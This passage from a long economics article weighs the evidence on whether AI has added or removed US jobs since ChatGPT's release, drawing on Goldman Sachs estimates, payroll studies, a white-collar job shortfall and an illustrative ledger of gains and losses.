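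Errors in measuring exposure also usually make a real effect look smaller. If half of the people in an "exposed" group hardly use AI, a two-point rise in unemployment among the others appears as a one-point rise in the whole group, which is the smallest rise Massenkoff and McCrory could detect. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, a 2026 review, notes that measures of exposure and use do not fully agree. Some clerical occupations rank high for what AI could do but low for what people use it for.

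*AI & Jobs*, the advocacy group TechEquity's survey of 28 widely cited publications, criticises exposure scores for another reason. More than half of the 13 publications that found or predicted significant displacement had used an AI model to judge which tasks AI could do. TechEquity uses this to criticise those studies, but poor exposure scores weaken reassuring studies just as much. However, the Brookings review describes a study by Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag that repeated the unemployment comparison with several measures and reached the same broad conclusion.

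The null results from the Yale and Anthropic researchers, Fairlie and Wu, and the Stanford review all rest on the Current Population Survey, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent findings would be. Data from Denmark provide separate support. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a national study from Denmark that found no discernible relationship between AI and overall employment. According to the Stanford review, a large Danish study that linked workers' use of AI to their employers found that tasks had changed but that employment, hours and earnings had not.

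### Reasons to expect slow change

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, thinks people should have expected the small effects. In his July 2026 essay *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right*, he argued that AI was still far from reliable and versatile enough to automate whole jobs, and that organisations would have to change a great deal before they could use it well. According to the summary accompanying Huxiu's Chinese translation, he forecasts that AI will be able to fully take over less than 5 per cent of work in the next ten years.

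His historical example is speech recognition. In 1997 the program Dragon NaturallySpeaking could already transcribe speech with 95 per cent accuracy. Consumers gained very little from it over the next two decades because of company takeovers, products that did not suit the market and compatibility problems. A technology can therefore work well long before it has much effect on the economy.

Acemoglu also notes that AI's gains have not yet appeared in productivity statistics. If companies were replacing large numbers of workers and still producing as much, output per worker would be rising quickly. Brynjolfsson is less sure that the gains are missing, because he saw a hint of such growth in the revised job figures for 2025.

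Even Acemoglu's modest forecast allows for larger job losses than anyone has measured so far. Five per cent of 160 million payroll jobs is eight million, or 800,000 a year if spread evenly over a decade, about four times Goldman's estimated rate of loss. Acemoglu is forecasting how much work AI could take over, not a net loss of jobs, since people can move to other tasks. He also thinks AI companies focus too much on automation, and that AI could increase unemployment and inequality unless they build more tools that help workers.

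David Autor, his colleague at MIT, made a narrower point in The Guardian the same month. MIT SHASS's *The AI jobs apocalypse probably isn't coming anytime soon* (2026) quotes him saying that many people had noticed that "the world is not changing as fast as they predicted". This remark is about speed and leaves open whether the eventual change will add or remove jobs.

### What the null results mean for Altman's claim

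The Economist's estimate of a million new jobs equals about 0.6 per cent of payroll employment, before subtracting any losses, and Goldman's estimate of the net loss over a year is smaller. Either estimate could be right even if the Yale index and the unemployment comparisons show nothing unusual. If AI had created a million jobs in some occupations and removed 700,000 from others, the index would have risen by only about half a point over nearly four years.

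The null results therefore neither confirm nor refute Altman's claim. An effect too small to measure is not necessarily zero, so the results don't prove that AI has created no net jobs or that the job losses Goldman estimated did not happen.

The comparisons would have shown a very large rise in unemployment among programmers, analysts and other exposed workers by mid-2026. They showed no such rise, which makes one part of Altman's case easier, because the new jobs have fewer losses to outweigh. But the comparisons are much better at ruling out mass lay-offs than at counting people whom companies never hired, and including them could still turn a small net gain into a small net loss.

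## The case that AI is already reducing employment

Economists who think AI has already reduced American employment argue that most of the loss comes from jobs that offices and call centres no longer fill. The SIEPR review cites human-resources executives who see AI's effects mostly in merged roles and avoided hiring.

A loss of jobs to AI would be easy to miss in 2026, when American employers were hiring and dismissing few people. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expects this "low-hire, low-fire" labour market to last another year. The evidence for a loss therefore comes mainly from payroll records, job advertisements and comparisons with earlier growth.

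### Goldman's monthly estimate

Elsie Peng, an economist at Goldman Sachs, estimated in April 2026 that AI had reduced American employment by a net 16,000 jobs a month over the previous year. About 25,000 jobs a month were lost where AI replaces workers, and 9,000 were gained where it helps them.

She separated the two groups by combining a standard score for exposure to AI with International Monetary Fund economists' index of how much a job still needs a person. Insurance claims clerks and bill collectors are at high risk of being replaced because AI can handle most of their core tasks. Lawyers, doctors and construction managers also have tasks that AI can do, but their work depends more on judgement, expertise or being on site.

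Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI is cutting 16,000 U.S. jobs a month*, notes that Peng inferred the totals from a regression, a statistical method that estimates how one thing varies with another, rather than counting individual jobs. An invented example shows how a small difference in growth can become a monthly total. If 10 million people work in easily replaced occupations, and AI slows the growth of those occupations by 3 percentage points a year, then after a year there are 300,000 fewer jobs than there would have been without AI, or 25,000 fewer a month.

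This kind of regression captures unfilled vacancies as well as dismissals, but if something else slowed job growth in the same occupations, its estimate of AI's effect could include that slowdown.

The Economist's figure for AI-related job cuts in 2026 is also 16,000 a month, but it averages lay-offs that employers announced and blamed on AI, whereas Peng's figure estimates jobs lost minus jobs gained, announced or not. The announcements have since almost stopped. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports that Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted a record 38,579 AI-related cuts in May but only 1,265 in October.

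Goldman strategist Sarah Dong wrote in an analysis reported at the start of December that AI's effect on the labour market had "become increasingly visible in recent months" (Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*). Lay-offs attributed to AI could fall while this effect grew if AI mainly reduces hiring, or if employers had become less willing to name AI as the reason for a lay-off.

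Data-centre jobs are the main uncertainty in Goldman's estimate. Peng's figures did not fully capture them, and it is less clear whether Goldman's later figure of 11,000 jobs lost a month does. Lichtenberg attributed the improvement to construction, which suggests that the later figure includes those jobs, but he also described it as a loss "in AI-affected industries", which may exclude them. Joseph Briggs, who helps lead Goldman's global economics team, later gave a range of 10,000 to 15,000 a month. The Miami Herald reports that he said the losses were in technology, management consulting and graphic design.

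In December Goldman estimated that the kinds of construction data centres depend on had 319,000 more jobs than the wider construction trend would imply, up from the 212,000 it reported at the end of May. The estimate rose by about 18,000 a month, although a change in method could account for part of the increase. If Goldman's monthly estimate of the net job loss from AI leaves these jobs out, they could offset the entire loss. Goldman's figures are therefore much better evidence that AI has reduced employment in some office occupations than that it has reduced total employment.

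### Young workers on company payrolls

The best-known evidence of missing hires comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford. The three economists suggest that young workers may be an early warning, as canaries once were for poisonous gas in mines. They used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for many American employers, to track employment by age and occupation.

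"Canaries in the Coal Mine?", a 2025 Stanford paper, found a 13 per cent relative fall in employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. The fall was clearest among software developers and customer-service representatives. Employment among older people in those two occupations stayed fairly steady or kept growing.

A company in trouble might cut all its junior staff, so the researchers adjusted for conditions at each employer, in effect comparing how a firm's young programmers had fared with how its young workers in jobs less exposed to AI had. They also found that the fall was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and did not find a similar fall where AI mainly helps people do their work. An ordinary slump in hiring would not obviously produce that pattern.

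The study's original timing was a problem because the fall appeared to begin around the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, when AI could do very little of a junior programmer's job and few companies had tried to use it for that. After Brynjolfsson and his colleagues added further controls, the fall among entry-level workers became notable only in 2024, according to SIEPR. This makes AI a more plausible cause, since the models were better by then and more companies used them, but it also means that something else probably explains the earlier weakness.

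The team published another update in August 2026. The opinion article *Why aren't employers hiring right now?* (St. Onge and Antoni, 2026) cites it to argue that recent graduates are the first to suffer when AI lets companies manage with the staff they have.

The payroll data could overstate the loss. The charts in the SIEPR review include only companies that were ADP customers throughout a five-year period, so that companies joining or leaving do not distort the trend. But this excludes companies founded during the period, including AI start-ups, which may employ many young developers.

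Other economists have found similar declines in hiring among young, exposed workers in the United States and Britain. SIEPR accepts that hiring fell markedly but says only that AI "may be partly" responsible for the difficulties of recent graduates. However, its review also cites evidence that companies that adopted AI for business use increased employment by 10 per cent over the next two years, and that Federal Reserve researchers found no sign that adoption had reduced companies' job postings.

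Beginners could have fewer opportunities even if these findings are correct. For example, a growing company may advertise as many jobs as before but ask for five years' experience.

### Graduates sorted by what they studied

Studies that sort people by occupation can miss graduates who never find a job in their field. A computer science graduate who works in a café counts as a café worker, and one who has never worked has no occupation. *Graduating into Disruption*, a US Census Bureau working paper from September 2026, avoids this by sorting new graduates by college major, which stays the same whatever job they find.

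Among graduates with the majors most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings fell by 13 per cent. Earnings fell partly because graduates moved into lower-paying sectors. Some of the people whom software companies or banks did not hire therefore found work elsewhere, and their loss appears in the earnings figure rather than the employment figure.

If these majors account for a fifth of graduates, a 5-point fall in their employment would lower employment among all graduates by only one point, which is small enough that Fairlie and Wu could have missed it. The education analyst Phil Hill thinks the research on majors strengthens the evidence that AI has played a part. But he writes in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market* (Hill, 2026) that the research does not rule out another cause, the technology industry's pullback after its earlier hiring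 boom.

Goldman has found a similar age pattern with different data. Peng compared workers under 30 with those aged 31 to 50 and found that the gap between their unemployment rates had widened sharply in the occupations most at risk of substitution by AI. The pay gap had also widened, by about 3.3 percentage points for each standard deviation of extra risk (a standard deviation measures how much the risk varies between occupations).

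In August Goldman published a broader study of more than 800 occupations. PYMNTS's *Goldman Finds Entry-Level Workers More Vulnerable to AI Displacement* (2026) reports its main conclusion, and the Chinese news site ifeng gives the figures in *华尔街投行巨头揭露AI正悄悄吃掉这些岗位* (2026). Each additional 10 per cent of exposure to AI was associated with annual hiring growth about 0.1 percentage points lower in the United States, France and Canada. For entry-level workers the difference was more than 0.2 points in the United States and more than 0.6 in Australia. At the American rate, an entry-level occupation with 50 points more exposure than another would grow about one percentage point a year more slowly, which would be hard to notice in a single year but would amount to about 5 per cent after five years.

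Low hiring can hurt experienced workers who lose a job as well as graduates who have never had one. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* that Goldman found displaced workers aged 35 and over were the worst hit, with job searches taking about five weeks longer.

### Call centres

The losses are easiest to see in customer service, the occupation Altman expected to be "totally, totally gone". Goldman's August study found that call-centre employment was below its historical trend by 39 per cent in the United States, 33 per cent in Canada and 27 per cent in Germany.

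The 39 per cent figure measures how far American call-centre employment has fallen below its earlier trend, not the share of jobs that have disappeared. If an industry had 100 jobs and was on course for 120, a fall to 73 would put it 39 per cent below trend but only 27 per cent below where it started. The gap also includes work that companies moved to cheaper countries, which reduces American employment but not the number of call-centre jobs worldwide.

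Goldman found similar patterns in software publishing, management consulting and advertising, and concluded that employment was already under pressure in industries where AI tools can replace people. Outside the United States, however, employment in information and communications as a whole was still close to or above its long-term trend. In August, Goldman summed up the effects as "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers".

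### A shortfall of 1.5 million white-collar jobs

*Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a report from November 2026, found a much larger gap across all white-collar work. The Burning Glass Institute published it with RAISE US, a non-profit that funds education and training for workers whom AI may displace. Boak (2026) reports in *AI is plowing through the workplace* that Gina Raimondo, a Democratic former commerce secretary, and Eric Holcomb, a Republican former governor of Indiana, founded RAISE US with more than $500 million. Its partners include Anthropic, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation.

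Researchers quoted in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) projected the 2005–2019 growth in white-collar employment forward to the present. On that trend, the United States would have had about 33.4 million white-collar jobs, but it had about 31.9 million, 1.5 million fewer. The researchers explained that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place".

About 700,000 of the shortfall is a fall in white-collar employment since April 2023. The other 800,000 are jobs that would have been added since then if white-collar employment had returned to its earlier path. The fall is firmer evidence because it doesn't depend on a forecast of what would have happened. The rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs over the same period, so white-collar employment was not simply following a general decline.

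The researchers also looked at job advertisements. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 per cent below its average for 2021 to 2026, while in the economy as a whole it had hardly changed. If 20 per cent of an industry's postings are normally entry-level, an 8 per cent fall takes the share to 18.4 per cent. The fall is modest, but it is what one would expect if companies were still hiring experienced people and giving some of the beginners' work to AI.

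The researchers caution that AI may not explain the whole gap, because higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed. The subtitle listed on the Burning Glass Institute's *All Research* page is less cautious. It reads "How AI is narrowing the first rung of office careers", followed by a more hopeful phrase about new routes between jobs.

Goldman's estimate is a net loss of 16,000 jobs a month to AI. If losses had run at that rate since April 2023, and all of them were white-collar, they would have totaled about 670,000 by the autumn of 2026, less than half of the 1.5 million shortfall. The true total would probably be lower, since the models of 2023 were much weaker. Either Goldman's method misses many of the job losses, or other causes account for most of the shortfall.

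The size of the shortfall also depends on which years set the trend. Gad Levanon, the Burning Glass economist whose research supports The Economist's count of new AI jobs, used 2015 to 2019, when white-collar employment grew by 1.9 per cent a year. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, he puts the shortfall at roughly 3 million, or 8 per cent, and thinks that even a cautious reading leaves 2 million. The two estimates do not cover quite the same jobs. If 3 million is 8 per cent of the expected total, that total is 37.5 million and the actual number of jobs is about 34.5 million, compared with 31.9 million in the other estimate.

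Levanon's findings of new AI jobs and a large shortfall are consistent. A bank can hire ten AI engineers and leave thirty analyst posts empty. His count of AI jobs measures gross job creation, while the shortfall is how far all white-collar employment, including those engineers, falls below an earlier trend.

### The reports of November 2026

At the start of November, several articles reported growing signs that AI was harming employment. *There Are Now Growing Signs That AI Is Hurting Employment* (Wilkins, 2026) traces them to a *Financial Times* article that drew on two items from social media: an analysis by Eric Basmajian, a financial researcher, and a Goldman Sachs chart or memo that people began circulating the next day.

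Basmajian examined the three industries that use AI most: information, professional services and finance. Their productivity growth had risen from a trend of 2.2 per cent to 5.0 per cent since 2022. He added that only about 15 per cent of jobs seemed to be affected so far.

As in the example of the lawyers, this reduces employment only if output growth does not rise as much as productivity growth. As a rough rule, a workforce grows at the rate of output growth minus the growth of productivity, or output per worker. If output in these industries grows by 4 per cent a year and productivity by 2.2 per cent, the workforce grows by 1.8 per cent. If productivity growth rises to 5 per cent and output growth stays the same, the workforce shrinks by 1 per cent. If output growth also rises by 2.8 points, to 6.8 per cent, the workforce still grows by 1.8 per cent.

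The *Financial Times* made a related objection, that measured productivity can rise because companies have fewer employees, whatever the reason. Basmajian's figure therefore does not show that AI made anyone more productive. The figure is also not independent of the white-collar shortfall. If employment in these industries falls and their output does not, the same fall in employment produces both the shortfall and the rise in measured productivity.

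The Goldman document showed that unemployment had risen more in industries more exposed to AI, even outside technology, and named finance, telecommunications, technical services and administration. This could matter because earlier overhiring might explain a rise limited to software companies, but a similar rise in insurance offices would need another explanation. The *Financial Times* warned that the figures covered only the United States and might reflect the country's economic troubles since the pandemic.

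Goldman's December tracker gave this case firmer support. It showed that subsectors using AI more had higher unemployment and, outside manufacturing, slower payroll growth, a relationship the bank called statistically significant. At the end of May, the bank had found only a slight link between AI adoption and unemployment among people under 30, and the unemployment rate for young technology workers had recently fallen back in line with the rate for other technology workers. By December, the young workers' rate was above the rate for technology workers as a whole.

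Goldman's finding conflicts with McCrory's finding of no relative rise in unemployment, but McCrory compared occupations by how much of their work people do with Claude, while Goldman compared industries by the share of their businesses that use AI. Goldman's results therefore also reflect whatever else has happened to those industries. More than 60 per cent of computing and publishing firms use AI, compared with 25 per cent of all American workplaces, and computing firms also hired unusually heavily during the pandemic.

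### From particular groups to total employment

The evidence for harm to particular groups is fairly strong. Data on payrolls, college majors and job advertisements point to fewer openings for beginners in work exposed to AI, and call-centre employment is well below its earlier trend in several countries. But some of the people affected found other work, so the national loss is not simply the sum of these losses.

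National job growth weakened after the strong August report that The Economist cited. St. Onge and Antoni point out that the economy grew at a rate of 3.4 per cent in the third quarter of 2026 but added only about 50,000 jobs a month. In November it lost 6,000 jobs, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000. Lichtenberg reports that specialist building contractors added 8,800 jobs that month and manufacturers of metal products, computers and electronics added 6,500, so all other employers together cut about 21,000.

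These are weak grounds for blaming AI. The margin of error on one month's change in payrolls is more than 100,000. According to Goldman Sachs, Briggs himself attributed the slowdown of late 2025 to uncertainty over tariffs and a sharp fall in immigration. When fewer people arrive, an economy needs fewer new jobs to keep unemployment steady. Unemployment had been close to 4.2 per cent for about a year and a half. If AI had been removing jobs while the labour force grew at its old pace, unemployment should have risen.

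The white-collar shortfall is a better basis for arguing that AI has caused a net loss, because it already counts new AI jobs in offices. An AI engineer at a bank is one of the 31.9 million, so most of The Economist's 730,000 additional professional jobs should not be subtracted again. The main gains left to subtract are in building and equipping data centres, which The Economist and Goldman both put at about 320,000 jobs. Assuming white-collar employment would have roughly followed its earlier path without AI, AI has caused a net loss if it accounts for more than about a fifth of the 1.5 million missing jobs.

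A fifth is not an implausible share. At Goldman's rate of 16,000 a month, AI would remove 320,000 jobs in 20 months, and the revised Stanford results suggest that young workers began to fare worse in 2024. By late 2026, however, data-centre construction was adding jobs about as fast as Goldman estimated AI was removing them. On these figures, the net effect on jobs could be slightly negative or slightly positive, even though AI had clearly made it harder for some people to find work.

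## Which jobs to count, and against what baseline

The Economist credits AI with a million new American jobs, while the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US find 1.5 million white-collar jobs missing. Both figures can be correct because they cover different workers. The million includes electricians who wire data centres but doesn't subtract insurance clerks whom nobody hired, who count only towards the white-collar shortfall.

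The estimates also use different baselines. The Economist starts in 2022 or 2023 and compares engineers, developers and builders with the wider groups they belong to over the same period. Burning Glass and RAISE US extend the 2005 to 2019 growth trend to the present.

In an invented example, the two methods give a gain and a shortfall from the same data. Over a few years, the number of engineers in a country rises from 100 to 110 while the number of accountants stays at 100, so the two professions together grow by 5 per cent. The Economist's method gives a benchmark of 105 engineers and counts five as above trend. If both professions used to grow by 10 per cent over such a period, the Burning Glass method gives a baseline of 220 jobs and a shortfall of ten.

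Either result could be badly wrong. If both professions would have grown by 10 per cent without AI, then AI has created no engineering jobs, and the five "extra" engineers appear only because accountancy's stagnation lowered the benchmark. But if both would have grown by just 2 per cent, perhaps because many people were retiring, the true baseline is 204 and AI has added six jobs.

The size of the shortfall therefore depends heavily on the assumed trend. If the projected path starts from actual employment at the end of 2019, lowering the assumed white-collar growth rate by about 0.7 percentage points a year eliminates the whole shortfall. Slower immigration and an ageing workforce could account for some of that difference.

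The starting date of a count can affect the result as much as the trend does. Economic Innovation Group's *The Trouble with Timing* (2026) points out that almost half of the fall in young people's employment in the original Stanford payroll study had happened by June 2023, so a count that began that summer would have missed that part.

### A ledger of gains and losses

Adding up job gains and losses by category avoids the need for a single baseline for the whole economy, but each category still needs its own. Bank Underground's *Generative AI* (2026), an article on a blog by Bank of England staff, separates several ways AI affects work. AI can make workers more productive, take over their tasks, or create new tasks. Data-centre construction needs a separate category because those jobs come from investment in AI and would exist even if nobody had yet used the software.

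The two largest gains are The Economist's above-trend figures: 320,000 jobs in construction and equipment, and 730,000 in the professions closest to AI. Goldman estimates that demand from higher productivity adds 9,000 jobs a month, or about 110,000 over a year, though the 730,000 probably already includes some of these.

On the other side, employers have blamed AI for 200,000 lay-offs since mid-2023. The missing hires are harder to count, but changes in the size of an occupation capture them along with dismissals. Customer service employment fell by about a tenth, or roughly 290,000 jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 3.5 million secretaries and administrative assistants at the start of 2023, so their 15 per cent fall is about 525,000 jobs. Together these two occupations lost roughly 815,000 jobs, about four times the number of lay-offs blamed on AI across the economy.

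Much of the secretarial decline would have happened anyway. The Bureau counted about four million secretaries and administrative assistants in 2016, and their number fell by an eighth over the next six years. At that pace, about 270,000 more jobs, or almost 8 per cent, would have gone by August 2026. The remaining loss of around 255,000, just under half of the actual fall, would be due to AI and all other new causes combined. The pandemic caused part of the earlier decline, so the underlying trend may have been slower and the share due to new causes larger. Customer service had no such long decline before 2023.

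The balance depends on how much of each line AI caused. The shares in this table are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

| Line | Reported jobs | Generous to AI | Middle | Harsh on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction and equipment | +320,000 | 80%: +256,000 | 60%: +192,000 | 40%: +128,000 |
| AI-related professions | +730,000 | 50%: +365,000 | 30%: +219,000 | 10%: +73,000 |
| Productivity-led demand | +110,000 | 50%: +55,000 | 50%: +55,000 | 50%: +55,000 |
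| Lay-offs blamed on AI | −200,000 | 50%: −100,000 | 75%: −150,000 | 100%: −200,000 |
| Customer service | −290,000 | 20%: −58,000 | 50%: −145,000 | 80%: −232,000 |
| Secretaries and assistants | −525,000 | 10%: −53,000 | 20%: −105,000 | 40%: −210,000 |
| **Balance** | | **+465,000** | **+66,000** | **−386,000** |

The total depends most on the professional line. In the middle column, lowering AI's share of those jobs from 30 to 20 per cent turns the small gain into a loss of about 7,000. The same change in the lay-offs line would move the total by only 20,000, although lay-offs get far more press attention.

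The tally counts some losses twice, because laid-off phone workers appear both as layoffs and as lost phone jobs. But it leaves out graphic designers, bookkeepers and others whom companies never hired. The 730,000 already reflects any junior developers who weren't hired, because it is based on how many people are employed in those professions.

The 10 per cent fall in hiring that The Economist reports for professional and business services cannot simply be added to the jobs lost, because hiring can fall while employment stays the same. A firm of 100 people that loses 20 a year must hire 20 to stay the same size. If people become more cautious about leaving and only 18 go, the firm hires 18, so its hiring falls by 10 per cent but it still has 100 employees.

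Asking workers directly does not solve the problem. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes in more detail the survey by Jeffrey Dixon, in which twice as many workers said they had found a job created by AI as said they had lost one to it. Between 3 and 4 per cent were unsure whether they had lost a job to AI, at least as many as said they had. If the answers held for all of the roughly 160 million Americans in work, almost five million people would have lost a job to AI and nearly ten million would have found one it created. Both totals are far higher than any other estimate, so many respondents were probably applying a loose standard when they decided whether AI was the cause.

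### Gains and losses inside the average

A net change in jobs near zero can result from large gains and losses that cancel each other out. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern inside American companies. Demand fell for occupations whose tasks AI could do, but companies that adopted AI became more productive and needed more labour overall, so the effect on total employment was modest.

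They also found that two occupations with the same average exposure can fare differently. If AI does almost all of two of an analyst's five tasks, the analyst can spend the time saved on the other three, where AI is little help. If AI speeds up all five tasks in another job a little, no task is left where the extra time is especially useful, so the analyst's job is safer. The researchers used companies' historical links with the universities they recruited from to separate AI's effect from a company's general success.

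Danish data point to job losses that a national total would not show. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) uses monthly records of every wage payment to follow companies that first used AI in 2023. Measured against each company's own earlier trend, employment at these companies was 6 per cent lower than at other companies after two years and 11 per cent lower by late 2025.

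Only adopters with fewer than 100 full-time workers fell behind in this way. They hired less but did not lay off more workers. Their employment in exposed occupations was 25 per cent below trend, compared with 7 per cent in other occupations. These companies employ too few people to affect the Danish total. Industries exposed to AI did lose jobs, but the researchers attribute only about a quarter of that loss to companies adopting AI.

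If the same share applied to American customer service, AI would account for about 73,000 of the 290,000 missing jobs, close to the figure in the ledger's generous column. The Danish estimate may leave out job losses at companies that lost business to a rival using AI. On the other hand, small companies may adopt AI after a burst of growth that could not have lasted, and a baseline that extends that growth would exaggerate their later losses.

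The result also differs from American evidence in the SIEPR review that companies adopting AI went on to grow faster. Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of baseline, since a company can grow faster than its competitors and still fall below its own earlier trend.

Gains may also take longer to appear than losses. An existing company can stop hiring as soon as it buys software, while a new company needs time to find customers. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) separates incumbents from later entrants across 84 industries. Its main estimates are negative for incumbents, positive for later entrants and slightly negative in total, but none is statistically distinguishable from zero. Weighting industries equally, instead of by their 1978 employment, makes the total positive but still not distinguishable from zero.

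The number of jobs that a given amount of automation removes can also depend on how companies respond. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which AI systems compete with people for vacancies. If the number of positions is fixed, every AI system hired leaves one more person without work, and unemployment rises by 23.7 percentage points. If companies can open new positions, unemployment rises by only about a sixth as much. These are model results, not a forecast, and they vary with the model's assumptions. For example, if AI costs as much as a human worker, unemployment rises by about nine points even when companies can open new positions, perhaps because they have no savings to spend on more staff.

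### Whether construction jobs last

Critics of data-centre job counts object that builders leave when the building is finished. A site might employ 1,500 people for two years and then 100 for the next thirty, so local residents would see few of the promised jobs in the fifth year.

But most construction work is temporary in this sense, and an electrician can spend an entire career moving from one site to the next. In the example, the 1,500 people who build the centre over two years do 3,000 years of labour, as much as the permanent staff do in thirty years.

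The national number of data-centre construction jobs depends on how many sites are being built at once. If developers start 100 sites a year, and each takes two years and employs 1,500 workers, then 200 sites are under way at any time, with 300,000 workers. That number stays the same as long as developers keep starting 100 sites a year. If they start only 50 a year, it eventually falls to 150,000, even though the country has more finished data centres than ever. Construction therefore adds jobs only while the pace of building is rising.

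The Economist's above-trend figure compares current employment with a benchmark, so it leaves out construction jobs that have already ended. A running total of everyone hired since 2023 would include them.

### Whether data centres add workers or borrow them

Many economists would call unemployment near 4 per cent full employment, meaning that most people who want a job and can do the available work already have one. At that level, a data centre has to recruit largely from other employers.

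If an electrician leaves a hospital project for a data centre, the effect on total employment depends on what happens to the old job. Suppose the hospital's contractor promotes an apprentice to fill it and hires a warehouse worker as the new apprentice, and the warehouse then hires someone who had been out of work. The data centre has added one job to the economy. But if the contractor can't find another electrician and the hospital opens a year late, the electrician has changed jobs and total employment is the same.

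The rapid pay growth among electrical contractors and equipment makers suggests that many workers were changing jobs. But higher pay also attracts people into a trade and persuades others to postpone retirement. The wider labour market also had room for more hiring, since there were about half as many vacancies per unemployed person as at the 2022 peak.

The same reasoning applies to losses. If a company replaces a clerk with AI and the clerk takes a job at a clinic that would otherwise have stayed unfilled, total employment has not fallen. If only 30 per cent of gains and 30 per cent of losses remain after such moves, the net gain in the middle column of the ledger is still positive but shrinks from 66,000 to about 20,000.

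The net gain could become a loss if workers move into the new jobs more easily than displaced workers move into other work. Electricians are scarce, so a data centre may hire most of its electricians from other building work, and a former clerk cannot quickly qualify to replace one. If 30 per cent of the gains remain but 50 per cent of the losses do, the middle column becomes a loss of about 60,000.

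Some economists would argue that, over several years, the number of people able and willing to work largely determines total employment. If a boom creates more jobs than there are workers, wages and prices rise, and the Federal Reserve raises interest rates until hiring slows elsewhere. On this view, AI's net effect on the number of jobs would tend towards zero however companies used it, and most of the benefit or harm would appear in pay. But employment can stay above or below that level for years, long enough to matter for a claim about the period since ChatGPT's release.

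Moving workers between employers also has some value. Irwin and Brown quote Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents: "Tighter job markets give workers options." An electrician with two offers can ask for better pay, even if the national job count stays the same.

### Whether AI investment displaced other investment

Data centres also compete with other projects for money and equipment. Heavy borrowing by AI companies can raise interest rates for a housing developer, and a factory may wait longer for a transformer because a data centre ordered first. Jobs on projects cancelled or delayed as a result should count as losses.

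Data centres can displace other construction, which can cancel the job gains even when total investment rises. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion, of which $7 billion buys imported chips and $3 billion pays for construction in the United States. If it displaces $3 billion of flats that would have used similar labour, investment rises by $7 billion and construction employment does not change.

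Building fewer flats would also inflate The Economist's figure for construction, because slower growth in ordinary construction lowers the benchmark for electrical contractors. The contractors would then appear further above trend, as the engineers did when accountancy stagnated.

Displacement was probably far from complete. Large technology companies paid for much of the data-centre construction from their own profits, and might otherwise have bought back shares or invested abroad. High interest rates had been discouraging housebuilding since 2022, before data-centre spending took off, and tariffs made materials more expensive for everyone. A developer who cancelled a block of flats in 2025 may therefore have done so for reasons unrelated to AI.

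Local comparisons can settle only part of this. If a data centre takes electricians from a hospital in the same county, county employment figures will reflect the loss. They won't if the electricians come from another state, or if higher interest rates stop a project a thousand miles away.

### Figures that would settle the question

Monthly job totals cannot separate these possibilities. The Argument, an American magazine, notes that if the technology sector loses 57,000 jobs in a year, that does not mean AI replaced 57,000 developers. It quotes the economist Pedro Serodio, who writes that national statistics are "not designed to track task-level AI reallocation at monthly cadence".

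Official occupation codes are also slow to change. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs* warns that standard data can miss work created by new technologies. The current American classification dates from 2018, so a "forward-deployed" AI engineer may be counted simply as a software developer. The guess about AI's share of the 730,000 professional jobs can outweigh every other guess in the ledger. Regular counts of AI roles, with separate figures for full-time staff and people who label data for a few hours a week, would replace it.

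The United States needs records like Denmark's that link the date each company began using AI to its monthly pay and hiring. *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (Monroe, 2026) describes what federal agencies already collect. *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) uses a model that separates company-wide productivity gains from changes in the work of particular types of employee. With linked records, economists could make that split for American companies and add up the jobs on each side.

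Resolving the dispute over borrowed workers would require different information about where data-centre workers were before and whether their old employers replaced them. The Census Bureau already tracks moves between jobs through employers' payroll records, but it would have to identify the contractors working on data centres. If most recruits came from outside the workforce, or if employers quickly replaced the workers they lost, the construction gains would be largely real.

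Better records would still leave the national baseline uncertain. Economists could narrow the range of plausible baselines by estimating how many people would have been available for work, given actual immigration and retirement, instead of extending the pre-pandemic growth trend. If this lowered expected white-collar job growth by 0.7 percentage points a year, there would be no shortfall to attribute to AI, but a reduction of only 0.2 points would still leave a shortfall of more than a million jobs.

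## Whether AI caused the hiring and the job cuts attributed to it

Even if economists agreed on which employment trend to use as a baseline, they would still have to explain why employment departed from it. A company that buys a lot of AI and hires many people may have been growing anyway, and one that blames AI for lay-offs may have had other reasons. Both the job gains that support Altman's claim and the losses that count against it may therefore have causes other than AI.

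### Hiring at companies that spend most on AI

Company data gives some support to Altman's impression that the heaviest adopters of AI were also hiring most. Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI’s Impact on Jobs*, studied 21,559 American companies that use Ramp for company cards and bill payments. They linked what each company paid AI suppliers to Revelio's monthly estimates of its staff.

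The researchers counted a company as an adopter once it had paid AI suppliers at least $100 a month for three months in a row, which excludes one employee's brief experiment. They measured how heavily it had adopted AI by dividing its AI spending in those three months by the number of staff it had just before them. They classed the top third of adopters as heavy adopters. They set no fixed spending threshold, although Wallstreetcn gives one of $30 per employee a month. Heavy adopters spent an average of $33.67 per employee a month, and the other adopters spent $2.78.

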